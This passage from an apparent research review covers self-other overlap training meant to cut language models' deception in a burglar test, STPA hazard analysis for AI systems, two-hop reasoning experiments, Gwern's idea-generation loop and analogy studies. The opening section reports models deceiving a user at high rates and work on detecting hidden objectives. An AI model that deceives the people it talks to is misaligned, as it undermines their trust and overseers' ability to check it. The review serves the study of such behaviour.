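In the test scenario, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one. Both want to steal the expensive object, but Bob doesn't know where it is and asks the model. Pointing him to the cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each of three models five times and tested every trained version on 250 variations of the scenario.

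| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With a prompt asking for honesty | After self-other overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation and instruction-following out of ten, Mistral stayed at about 7.3, while Gemma fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and CalmeRys from 9.0 to 8.5. Deception also fell in two new stories, at least in the larger models. In a story about a treasure hunt, Gemma's and CalmeRys's deception rates fell from about 100% to zero, but Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. In the other, about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%.

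The results for the two larger models are more convincing than those for Mistral. A model that guesses between the two rooms will look deceptive half the time, and Mistral's deception rate before training averaged only 57% across seven reworded versions of the burglar story. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives Mistral's rates as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after, so the starting rate probably depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the test.

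Another, simpler explanation for the improvement is that the model merely learned to name the room with the valuable object. That habit would score just as well on the burglar test. A thief recommending a room to himself would choose the one with the expensive object, and training makes the model process the question about Bob as it processes the question about itself, so it names that room to Bob as well. The treasure hunt makes a very narrow version of the habit unlikely, but that scenario also involves telling a rival where to find something he wants, so it can't rule out a slightly broader version.

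Gemma's internal measurements add to the doubt. If greater overlap caused the honesty, overlap should have risen in Gemma too. But on the measure the researchers used for the other models, the difference between Gemma's two sets of activity stayed at 0.527. They then measured another part of the network, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. That may well be the right place to look, but they chose it after the original measure had shown no change.

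Another objection is that an assistant that doesn't distinguish its own wants from the user's might be less useful. If a user asked for coffee, it might fetch one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested a related ability. They told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought the object was. After training, Mistral and Gemma always answered correctly, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time, so the models could still separate Bob's beliefs from their own. The test did not cover wants, which are the concern in the coffee example.

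The researchers also ran a small simulation. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent has to follow it. The blue agent earns a reward for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, where the red one gets stuck. The researchers trained the blue agent until it did this, then added the overlap loss and a term that stopped its movements from changing too much. The test is informative because they kept the reward for deception in place. After 10,000 more rounds, the blue agent's behaviour was closer to that of an agent with no incentive to deceive. The agents were tiny, though, each with two layers of 64 artificial neurons.

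Nobody knows whether the overlap would last in a system that goes on learning. A child who watches a friend eat a biscuit tastes nothing, and quickly learns which biscuits are her own. Learning from experience therefore tends to make the representations of self and other more distinct. People keep some overlap anyway, so the brain presumably has some way of protecting it. Carauleanu and colleagues copied the overlap but not whatever protects it, so later training might remove it. They also left for future work any tests on models trained to hide their intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model to lie more may change only simple, reflex-like lying and not planned deception. The same could be true of fine-tuning a model to lie less.

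Later research has mostly pursued related ideas. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) calls self-other overlap "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on finding the right representations inside the model. The paper instead proposes a system that uses its own decision-making to infer what others are trying to do. In a test on a 15-by-15 grid, the system started from an agent that had learned to collect food, and watched a different agent head for one edge while a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds of training, it could imitate the agent heading for the edge and perform almost as well, so it had apparently learned to ignore the decoy.

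Kuhn and colleagues' system only infers what another agent wants, and two other simulations suggest that such inference is not enough to make an agent care about another's interests. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave each agent an internal state to keep healthy, as an animal must keep itself fed. Agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress affected their own state, and seeing the distress was not enough. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) likewise found that better inference about an opponent increased cooperation only modestly and did not replace giving weight to the opponent's interests.

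In that second simulation, empathic agents kept cooperating with partners who defected every time, and ended each round about five points behind them. The burglar test has a similar weakness, since a model passes by telling a thief where the valuables are. A sensible person would refuse to answer, but refusing wasn't one of the two replies allowed.

Newer methods train honesty more directly than self-other overlap does. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes several from 2025. OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty independently of how well the model had done the task. Another group trained models to admit factual mistakes, and found that the models also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. These methods are stronger baselines than the honesty prompt that Carauleanu and colleagues compared with self-other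 overlap.

Alignment researchers already knew of this idea, since Carauleanu and colleagues cite AI systems from 2018 and 2019 that modelled other agents by taking their perspective. Seven years later, people still disagree about how to map human empathy onto a network, including which part of empathy matters and what in the network should correspond to it.

### Safety engineering: accidents in which nothing breaks

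Control theory studies how a controller keeps a process within limits by acting on it and observing the result, as a thermostat does with a heater. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Nancy Leveson used this idea in the early 2000s to propose a new model of accidents. While traditional methods look for the part that might break, Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control in the whole system, including the people, procedures and organisations around the machine. Such a failure can happen even when every part works as designed.

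Leveson and a colleague, Thomas, turned the model into a procedure called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Two Google engineers used it part-time for five months and found defects in the company's services. According to Google, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

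An invented example shows how the procedure's four steps work. An online pharmacy uses an AI assistant to approve repeat prescriptions. The assistant reads the patient's record, then approves the order or holds it for a pharmacist. Approved orders go to a dispensary, which posts them.

The analyst begins with the losses the pharmacy wants to avoid, such as serious harm to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that a patient receives a medicine that interacts dangerously with another. The analyst reverses this hazard to get a rule the system must enforce: no such medicine may leave the building.

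Next the analyst draws the control structure, which shows what each person or system controls and what information it gets back. The pharmacist sets the assistant's instructions and can switch it off. The assistant controls the dispensary by approving or holding orders, and relies mainly on the patient's record for information.

In the third step the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe, under four headings. For placing an order on hold, the answers might be these:

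| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The assistant approves the order although the patient has just started an interacting drug |
| The controller takes it, but in a harmful form | The assistant holds the order but leaves the new drug out of its note, so the pharmacist releases it |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant places the hold after the parcel has left |
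| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The hold expires on a Sunday, when no pharmacist is working, and the order goes out |

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose hospitals send new prescriptions to the pharmacy once a night. On Tuesday morning, a hospital prescribes a patient a blood thinner. At noon the assistant reads the patient's record, which was last updated on Monday night, finds no conflict and approves a painkiller that can cause bleeding when taken with the new drug. The assistant reasoned correctly from the record, the record system updated on schedule, and the dispensary packed the right pills. Testing the language model alone, however thoroughly, would not have found the problem. A second check against live hospital data just before posting would prevent the accident.

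Mylius's review of earlier work gives a rough idea of when AI safety writers took up STPA. It cites Dobbe (2022), Koessler and Schuett (2023) and Khlaaf (2023), who all argued for or proposed using it on AI. Rismani and colleagues applied it to case studies of narrow AI systems in 2024, and Ayvali applied it to the wider process of AI development in 2025. Dobbe's work came about twenty years after Leveson's accident model and four years after the STPA handbook.

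Of the three transfers, the one from safety engineering comes closest to being an idea that alignment writers missed. It was public, engineers in several industries used it, and it bears on a question that AI developers have to answer. Differences in terminology may have been part of the obstacle. Mylius explains that "control" in AI safety usually means safeguards against a model that may be trying to cause harm, whereas Leveson uses it for any command or constraint on a process. Someone who searched both literatures for "control" would have found many papers but few connections between the two fields.

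By 2025 several papers had recommended STPA, but Mylius found that the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and described no structured method in detail. Companies may do more than they publish. If they don't, the problem has shifted from bringing the idea into the field to getting people to use it.

There are also reasons to be cautious about applying STPA to AI. *From Silos to Systems* notes that an AI system's capabilities can be probabilistic and spread over many components, which makes its hazards harder to predict, and argues that STPA needs adapting for this. Nobody can list everything a language model might do with a patient's message, whereas the pharmacist in the example can list what a dispensary does with an order. STPA also doesn't change the model's aims. It shows where a bad decision could get through,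 so it helps more with checking AI systems than with giving them the right aims. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, but the evidence is a demonstration on one scenario, with no comparison between teams that used it and teams that didn't.

Mylius suggests that language models could take over more of the analysis from human experts. The procedure suits them because it breaks a vague worry into many small questions. A pharmacy with thirty control actions would have 120 questions in the third step alone, and a model could draft all the answers for the pharmacist to judge. This is level 3 on the prompting scale because a person has supplied the method.

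## Joining facts learned separately: two-hop experiments and Gwern's background search

A model trained on both of Swanson's sets of articles has learned each link in his argument about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, but it may not have learned his conclusion. In experiments with much simpler facts, models often fail to combine facts they learned separately.

Their usual test is the two-hop question, which takes two facts to answer. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between the two facts, and his name appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model can write out the intermediate step before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. If it answers at once, it has to join the facts in its internal computation.

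### Why two facts need not give a third

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Russ is married to Hay", which makes it more likely to produce "Hay" after text about Russ. Training on another document, which says Hay was born in a city called Showing, makes it more likely to produce "Showing" after text about Hay. Neither document changes the model's answer when someone asks where Russ's spouse was born.

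To answer that at once, the model has to look up Hay and then use Hay to look up Showing in one pass through its layers, which process text in a fixed order. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, suggest why this fails. Training on the first sentence shapes the model's internal representation of Hay to serve as an answer, and that representation may not work as the input to another lookup. The problem disappears if the model writes "Hay" down, because it then reads the name like any other word.

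They invented 693 such chains of person, spouse and birthplace, so that the answers could not have been in any model's earlier training data. For 450 chains, the new training data contained both the single facts and the two-hop questions with answers, to show the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, each in its own document and in 30 wordings. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, then asked them two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

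The models did well when they could write out their reasoning, but without it they scored no better than chance, even though they recalled the individual facts perfectly. The two models that allowed a finer measurement gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first was to train the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, because a single pass can use both facts only if the first lookup happens in an earlier layer than the second. This didn't help. Order alone could not have explained scores at chance, since about half the pairs would be in the right order if facts were stored in layers at random. The second repair was to reward the model for representing the bridge partway through its computation, which it learned to do on the training questions but not on new ones.

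Other arrangements of the same kind of facts did work, at least some of the time.

| Where the model met the two facts | Two-hop answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Sometimes correct |
| Both invented, in the prompt among ten unrelated chains | Sometimes correct |
| One invented, the other known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

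For the last row, they taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, for instance that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions about those things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model could recall the real-world fact about 65% of the time, so 20% is a little under a third of the highest score it could have reached. Nobody had written about Nadia and Scala's creator together, so the model must have joined the facts itself.

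The second row is the discouraging one for cross-field transfer. When two facts share a document, training can link the first person directly to the final city, so the model doesn't have to join the facts. Balesni and colleagues infer that models more easily combine knowledge that people have already put together. Distant literatures lack this advantage because people haven't put them together.

The same effect can make a model look better at joining facts than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because many texts mention her and the country together. They therefore removed questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together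 in training.

### Inferring a fact from thousands of hints

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) got a more hopeful result in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document stated this, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance was enough to identify it.

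After about 5,000 such statements for each hidden city, they asked the model what City 50337 was, without letting it write out its reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When they asked which food people commonly eat there and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the correct dish a 57% probability.

In another of their five tasks, a model had to learn how biased each coin was by training on the results of single flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' absolute accuracy was low, but the probabilities given by 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4 were enough to identify the coin. So training can combine evidence from more than a hundred documents into one conclusion.

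The two sets of results are compatible. In the city task, treating City 50337 as Paris helps the model predict every distance it trains on, so training keeps rewarding the inference. Training doesn't reward joining the single facts about Russ and Hay, because the model can predict each sentence on its own. Most findings in distant literatures are probably like the facts about Russ and Hay. For example, a model can predict a cardiologist's paper on blood viscosity just as well without connecting it to Raynaud's.

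Treutlein and colleagues also warn against expecting much from their result. Performance varied widely and fell on more complex structures. Models that had inferred two arithmetic functions separately beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when applying one after the other, and by 20 when adding or subtracting them. The training data were also purpose-built, whereas hints in a real library are scattered among irrelevant documents.

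### What newer models can do

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. Their questions chained real facts from Wikidata, a public database, as in "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They used a chain only if the model could answer each link separately. To limit shortcuts, they also dropped chains in which Wikidata directly linked non-neighbouring entities. In the chains they kept, such entities may still appear together on some web page.

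DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined facts more accurately when the facts were in the prompt than when they had to recall them. On two-hop questions, accuracy was between 37% and 64% from memory, and 100% when the prompt contained the facts under made-up names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains. On questions with four or more hops, accuracy from memory was at most 12%, while Kimi still answered 81% of four-hop questions correctly from facts in the prompt.

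These figures are well above the 20% that Balesni and colleagues found, but the tests differ too much for the comparison to show progress. The 2026 models had learned both facts in pretraining, from many varied texts.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides evidence on how much the way models learn facts affects their ability to combine them. Shi taught three models with seven or eight billion parameters new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could combine facts from pretraining on about half of comparable questions, but after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts they answered only about 30% correctly. In 25% to 56% of their errors, they gave the bridge itself, answering "Japan" instead of naming its head of state.

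Shi then looked at the model's internal representation of "the country she is a citizen of". Fine-tuning had not moved it any closer to the model's normal representation of Japan at the layers where the second lookup reads it. When Shi replaced only this representation with the normal one, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in one model. The second lookup had been working, but with the wrong input, which is close to what Balesni and colleagues had guessed.

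Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss. Let h be the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship", and e its state when it reads "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan", both at the same layer. The added term is

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Training reduces this distance until the rest of the network processes the phrase and the name similarly. Another loss term keeps the representations of other people's countries unchanged. With both terms, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly, a higher share than with facts from pretraining.

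So the two-hop failure isn't a fixed limit of language models. But Shi had to specify which phrase should match which country, which is impossible for a connection nobody has noticed.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a small network trained from scratch on symbols. The network learned every fact and was trained to combine some of them. It could then use a fact as the second step of a new combination if that fact had been a second step in training. If the fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. Changing the network so that information passed twice through the same layers largely removed the problem. If large models behave similarly, the facts they find hardest to use silently are those that no text builds on, which is often the case for overlooked findings.

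Frontier models have also become better at silent reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much better results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including chains of lookups. It roughly estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, completes half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. The same team had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new figure is imprecise because Astra comes close to the top of the test suite, but results from 2024 clearly understate what current models can do.

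### From joining ideas to finding them

Most of these limits on silent reasoning matter less for an automated alignment researcher (AAR), because it can write out its reasoning at length. The experiments suggest that an AAR will usually make a simple connection between two ideas once both are written out, but mapping a mechanism from one field to another is much harder than looking up a birthplace.

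Written reasoning doesn't obviously supply the second idea. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" specifies both steps, which are to identify the spouse and then recall the birthplace. The problem of the corner-cutting coding agent doesn't specify what else to recall. The model could continue from "tax offices face something similar" once it had written that sentence, so the difficulty is now in thinking of the second idea rather than in joining the two.

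In another test, a little closer to this situation, Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 arbitrary labels and asked for any label exactly two steps from a starting one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly named a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time but a label two steps away only 9–40% of the time, even though the prompt contained all the connections. A chain question specifies which link to follow at each step, whereas here the models had to choose the links themselves and check that no shorter route existed. With written reasoning they would presumably do far better on a list this short, since they could work through it systematically, but they have no such list for the concepts in their memory.

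### Gwern's proposal

The essayist Gwern Branwen proposed a way around this in *LLM Daydreaming*, his response to Patel's question. If nobody knows which second idea to supply, a system can try ideas at random and check the results.

Gwern starts from the observation that human researchers keep thinking in the background when they aren't working on anything in particular. Occasionally a good idea surfaces this way, as do puns and worries, with no connection to what the person was doing. Neuroscientists associate this wandering with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become active when a person has no task. A chatbot has nothing comparable, since it computes only when someone sends it a prompt. Gwern admits he doesn't know how the brain produces such thoughts, and offers his loop as one plausible mechanism.

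It has four steps:

1. A program draws two concepts at random from a store of facts, notes or passages.
2. A generator, which is a language model, looks for a link between them. Gwern's sample prompt tells it to avoid the obvious and to consider, among other things, whether the two concepts represent a similar problem or solution in different fields.
3. A critic, also a language model, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
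4. The system adds the results that pass to the store, where they can become one half of a later pair.

The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as most people can laugh at a pun they couldn't have made up. Gwern thinks it is enough for the loop to combine concepts in pairs. If an idea needs three concepts, the loop can join two, store the result and pair it with the third later. This fails when none of the three pairs is interesting by itself, but he suspects such cases are too rare to worry about. He also points out that a pair that produced nothing useful may be worth trying again after the system has learned more.

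The random draw does what a person does at levels 2 and 3 of the prompting scale, so nobody has to know in advance that two ideas belong together.

This search is expensive because nearly every pair is worthless. Gwern calls the extra cost a "daydreaming tax". Using the human brain as a rough guide, he puts the ratio of background thinking to ordinary work at no more than about 20 to 1, and suggests that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task as the model alone. Someone who wants an email rewritten won't pay twenty times the price for a small chance of an insight about something else. Restricting the search to the user's own subject would reduce the cost, but it would also remove far-fetched links, which may be the most valuable.

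Gwern expects the buyers to be heavy users, researchers and autonomous agents, which would include AARs. He also expects AI companies to run such loops themselves and train smaller, cheaper models on the results. A competitor can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers to questions, but can't easily copy insights it doesn't know to ask about.

### The arithmetic of pairs

A worked example shows where the loop is likely to struggle. The rates in it are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

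Take a store of 10,000 concepts, which is small for a model that has read whole disciplines. The number of different pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

If one pair in a million leads to something valuable, about 50 pairs are valuable. If the generator costs one cent per pair, checking every pair costs about $500,000, or $10,000 per valuable idea, which many research funders would consider a bargain.

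If the critic passes all 50 valuable ideas and just 1% of the rest, it lets through about 500,000 bad ideas, so only one in 10,000 of those that pass is valuable. If a researcher needs five minutes to reject a bad idea, reading them all takes more than 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work, and costs far more than the computing.

| Share of bad ideas that the critic wrongly passes | Bad ideas that survive | Valuable share of the survivors |
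|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 50 | 1 in 2 |

Using several critics in a row filters out more bad ideas than using one, but it helps less when the critics make the same mistakes. Three critics that each pass 1% of bad ideas would leave about 50 bad ideas if their mistakes were independent. But copies of one model, or different models trained on much the same text, will tend to pass the same plausible nonsense. Critics will also reject some good ideas. If each keeps 80% of the good ideas it receives, three in a row keep about half.

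Fixing one side of the pair doesn't help much either. An alignment team could compare 100 unsolved problems with each of the 10,000 concepts, making a million pairs at a total cost of only $10,000, or a cent each. On the same assumptions, the team would get one valuable idea among about 10,000 false ones, the same proportion as before. The proportion improves only if useful pairs are more common among real problems than among random concepts, or if the critic gets better. The first condition is quite plausible, because an answer to a problem that people have worked on for years would at least be useful.

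The fourth step is the most fragile. If all 500,000 false survivors go back into a store of 10,000 concepts, fewer than one random pair in 2,000 in the next round will consist of two original concepts. The rest will include at least one of the loop's own products, nearly all of which are wrong. Gwern hopes that good ideas will compound, but with a critic like this one, errors would compound much faster. He suggests that results may need outside review before the system saves them, because the search can find ideas that merely fool its critic.

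For an outcome-gradable task, the critic can be an experiment instead of a language model. Fluent writing is less likely to get a bad idea past an experiment. But a training experiment costs far more than a cent, so a team could afford one only for ideas that had already passed a cheaper filter.

### Attempts to build it

Several people have tried versions of the loop. The engineer Sean Goedecke thought it was such a good idea that he had been trying to build it for some time before Gwern's essay appeared, and he reports that it isn't easy.

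The most pointed test is *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, in which a developer called zby tried to find out whether models could reinvent Gwern's own idea. The project used models available before mid-2025, presumably to rule out training on Gwern's essay. It gave them descriptions of concepts from a prepared set, had them write a draft and then an essay, and used a language model to score the results. zby reports that DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rediscovered the loop, including the critic and the feedback step.

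That is a success at combining ideas if the essays hold up, and zby tells readers to check them by hand. But the project did not draw its concepts at random. Someone who already knew the answer had assembled them, much as Jung and colleagues put the true source into every pool of candidates. The success is therefore weak evidence of how often a blind search would have reached the same set.

*Daydream // Residue (2026)* is closer to what Gwern described. It runs on a schedule with no task, samples from a collection of saved articles, notes, feeds and its own earlier output, and looks for the same mechanism described in different terms in unrelated fields. A separate evaluation step filters its output. "Most runs produce nothing," according to the project's overview. Between 14 and 23 May 2026 it published 18 pieces, most of them a one- or two-minute read, on subjects such as naming, infrastructure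 and music. A person still chose what went into the collection, and an essay about a shared pattern is far from being a testable hypothesis.

Two other projects each address one step of the loop. *ReMIND (2026)* gives a model two concepts chosen by a person, such as the periodic table and tarot divination, and runs the same prompts in a "wake" and a "dream" mode. The modes differ only in how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, so the system varies only the generator.

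*Interrupting the Loop (2026)* examines what models write when they have no task, and finds that changing the subject at intervals makes the text more surprising and better connected. This gives some support to the random draw, since a model left alone seems to stay near where it started. But the scores come from a language model judging surprise, connection and coherence in short stretches of narrative, so a far-fetched link between blood viscosity and tarot could score well on surprise without being true.

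## Experiments that prompt people and models to borrow from another field

Gwern's loop draws its second idea at random because nobody knows which one to ask for. The loop also depends on the system being able to use that idea. A well-known experiment from 1980 tested whether people could recall a relevant idea (retrieval) and apply it to a new problem (mapping), and researchers have since given language models similar tasks.

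### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker had devised. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up there.

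Most of the students also read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that a small group can pass safely but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits his army into groups, sends one down each road, and has them all reach the fortress at once. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. The match isn't perfect, since the mines would blow up the army itself, whereas strong rays would harm the surrounding tissue.

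| What the students had read | Told that it might help? | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% of 50 |
| The general's story, still in front of them | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| The general's story and two irrelevant ones, from memory | No | 20% of 15 |
| The same three stories, from memory | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| The general's story alone, from memory | No | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | Yes | 76% in total |

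So most students could map the story onto the puzzle, but many didn't think to do so until someone told them to. The groups were small, and the 20% success rate without a hint may overstate how many students made the connection on their own. Two of the three who succeeded gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one in fifteen did.

Forgetting doesn't explain the failures. Students who had memorised three stories recalled about 33 of the 43 statements in the general's story whether or not they got the hint, and all of them remembered that the roads spread out like the spokes of a wheel. Having the puzzle in mind while reading the story didn't help. Another 20 students tried the puzzle, read the story and then tried again, and 35% of them solved it on the second attempt without a hint.

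Later studies also found that people often fail to apply a story's solution to a new puzzle without a hint. Pedone et al. (2001) estimated that, across the 1980 experiments and a 1983 series, about 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30% with a story very unlike the puzzle, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that students without the hint did no better than students who had never read the story. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people transfer solutions spontaneously much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look unalike on the surface. Problems in distant literatures nearly always look unalike in this way.

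The short hint in these experiments helped students a lot. It told them that one of three stories they had just read might be useful, which left them far less to search than "look in other fields" would. Gick and Holyoak suspected that students tried each story in turn, and pointed out that this would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything in memory might provide a useful analogy. An AAR given only a problem is like a student without the hint, except that it has whole disciplines to search.

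Borrowing can also discourage reasonable ideas and carry over bad ones. Among students who had read no story, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, both reasonable things to try. Only 2% of those who had read about the attack did so. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Many proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, and 42% of those students went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time. That can't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

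Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same puzzle to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. From the puzzle alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radiation source directly into the tumour. When the prompt also included the general's story, it proposed converging rays and could identify which parts of the story and the puzzle corresponded. When they added two irrelevant stories, it proposed the injection again. After they prompted it to consider the earlier stories, it picked out the general's story and returned to converging rays.

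Gick and Holyoak saw the same pattern in students, although the GPT-3 result rests on only a few conversations. The puzzle and its answer appear in many psychology texts, so GPT-3 had probably trained on both. If so, its answer to the bare puzzle shows a model failing to retrieve an idea it had learned. The puzzle has the same contamination problem as Swanson's cases when it is used to test newer models.

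### Inspiration from a random source

Gick and Holyoak chose a story that contained the answer, whereas nobody chooses the sources in Gwern's loop, and most of them contain no answer. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), Liu, Dubova and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tested whether random sources help people and models invent things.

In one experiment, researchers asked 140 people and seven language models to invent new features for ten everyday products, including a backpack, a sofa and a car. In one condition, each product came with a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as an octopus, a pickle, a tornado or a government. The inventor had to describe a property of the source and turn it into a feature of the product. In the other condition, the inventor had no source and had to identify something users needed and propose a feature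 that met that need.

The researchers used 100 pairs of product and source. Seven people and all seven models each produced one idea per pair, for 1,400 ideas in total, and the condition without sources produced another 1,400. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, then rewrote all 2,800 as one- or two-sentence product descriptions that didn't mention the source. This hid differences in style that readers might have used to tell which ideas came from a machine.

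About 1,000 other people rated the descriptions as if they were judging pitches on a television show for investors. Each idea received about ten ratings from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether it deserved investment.

A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's with or without a source, but a source did not make them more original on average. With a source, o3 averaged 3.83 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.76, well above the other five models.

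For both people and models, ideas tended to be more original when the product and source were further apart, an effect that the averages don't show. Liu and colleagues estimated this distance by comparing sentences from the Wikipedia articles on each product and source. Sneakers paired with a sofa led to extra cushioning, whereas a car paired with an octopus led one person to propose a vehicle that climbs on tentacles, and o3 to propose a car with suction pads that parks itself on steep walls.

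People gained from a source at almost any distance. Across all pairs, a source made the seven models' combined ideas slightly less original, but this difference disappeared once the researchers excluded the closest fifth of pairs. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing measurable over all 100 pairs, but they gained 0.12 points on the more distant half and 0.24 on the most distant tenth.

Those last two figures are tentative. The most distant tenth contains ten pairs, so the larger gain comes from 20 ideas by two models. Liu and colleagues also looked at several cut-offs. Even at 0.24, the gain is smaller than the 0.36 people got from an average source.

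### Thorns and water

People and models also borrowed differently from the same source, with people tending to copy how it looks or feels and models tending to copy how it works. Given a pickle and a car, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches in the bodywork. Given a cactus and a backpack, people suggested adding thorns to deter thieves, while a model suggested a backpack that collects drinking water from the air.

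Psychologists studying analogy call these surface and structural transfer. Liu scored all 1,400 ideas that had a source on a scale from 1 (purely surface) to 5 (purely structural). People's ideas mostly scored near the low end and models' ideas near the high end. A single researcher did this scoring by hand, so independent scoring by other people would have made the result more convincing. The difference is large, though, and easy to see in the examples.

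Among people's ideas, those that scored higher on structural transfer were rated clearly more useful but hardly any more original. People's most original ideas with a source were about as original as the models' best, but 0.81 points less useful. One, a pickle-inspired desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, averaged 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

In a preliminary check of whether low effort explained the people's answers, Liu and colleagues told several models to answer like a lazy human. The models' answers became shorter but remained mostly structural. When told to answer like an artist who notices how things look, the models began proposing pickle-green cars too. So the models could make surface transfers, and a sentence of instruction was enough to change which kind of transfer they made.

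This is encouraging for the mapping half of cross-field transfer. An alignment method that borrows only the vocabulary of immunology is as superficial as a green car, while models that borrow the mechanism have at least started on the part that could help. But most people know roughly how a cactus stores water, and a mechanism from a specialist literature may be harder to extract correctly.

### Do models already look far enough?

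Liu and colleagues suggest that a source helps only when it leads an inventor to ideas they would not have reached anyway. People's ideas usually stay close to the product, so nearly any source broadens them. A model may already range widely without one because it has seen far more text. By a high estimate, a person has encountered 1.7 billion words by the age of 60. The study's three models with public weights trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which Liu and colleagues roughly equate to 6,600 to 7,900 human lifetimes.

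In the user-need condition, the models received no source to borrow from, but raters still found their ideas more original than people's. If this finding is right, the claim that models rarely connect distant fields unless asked is partly wrong.

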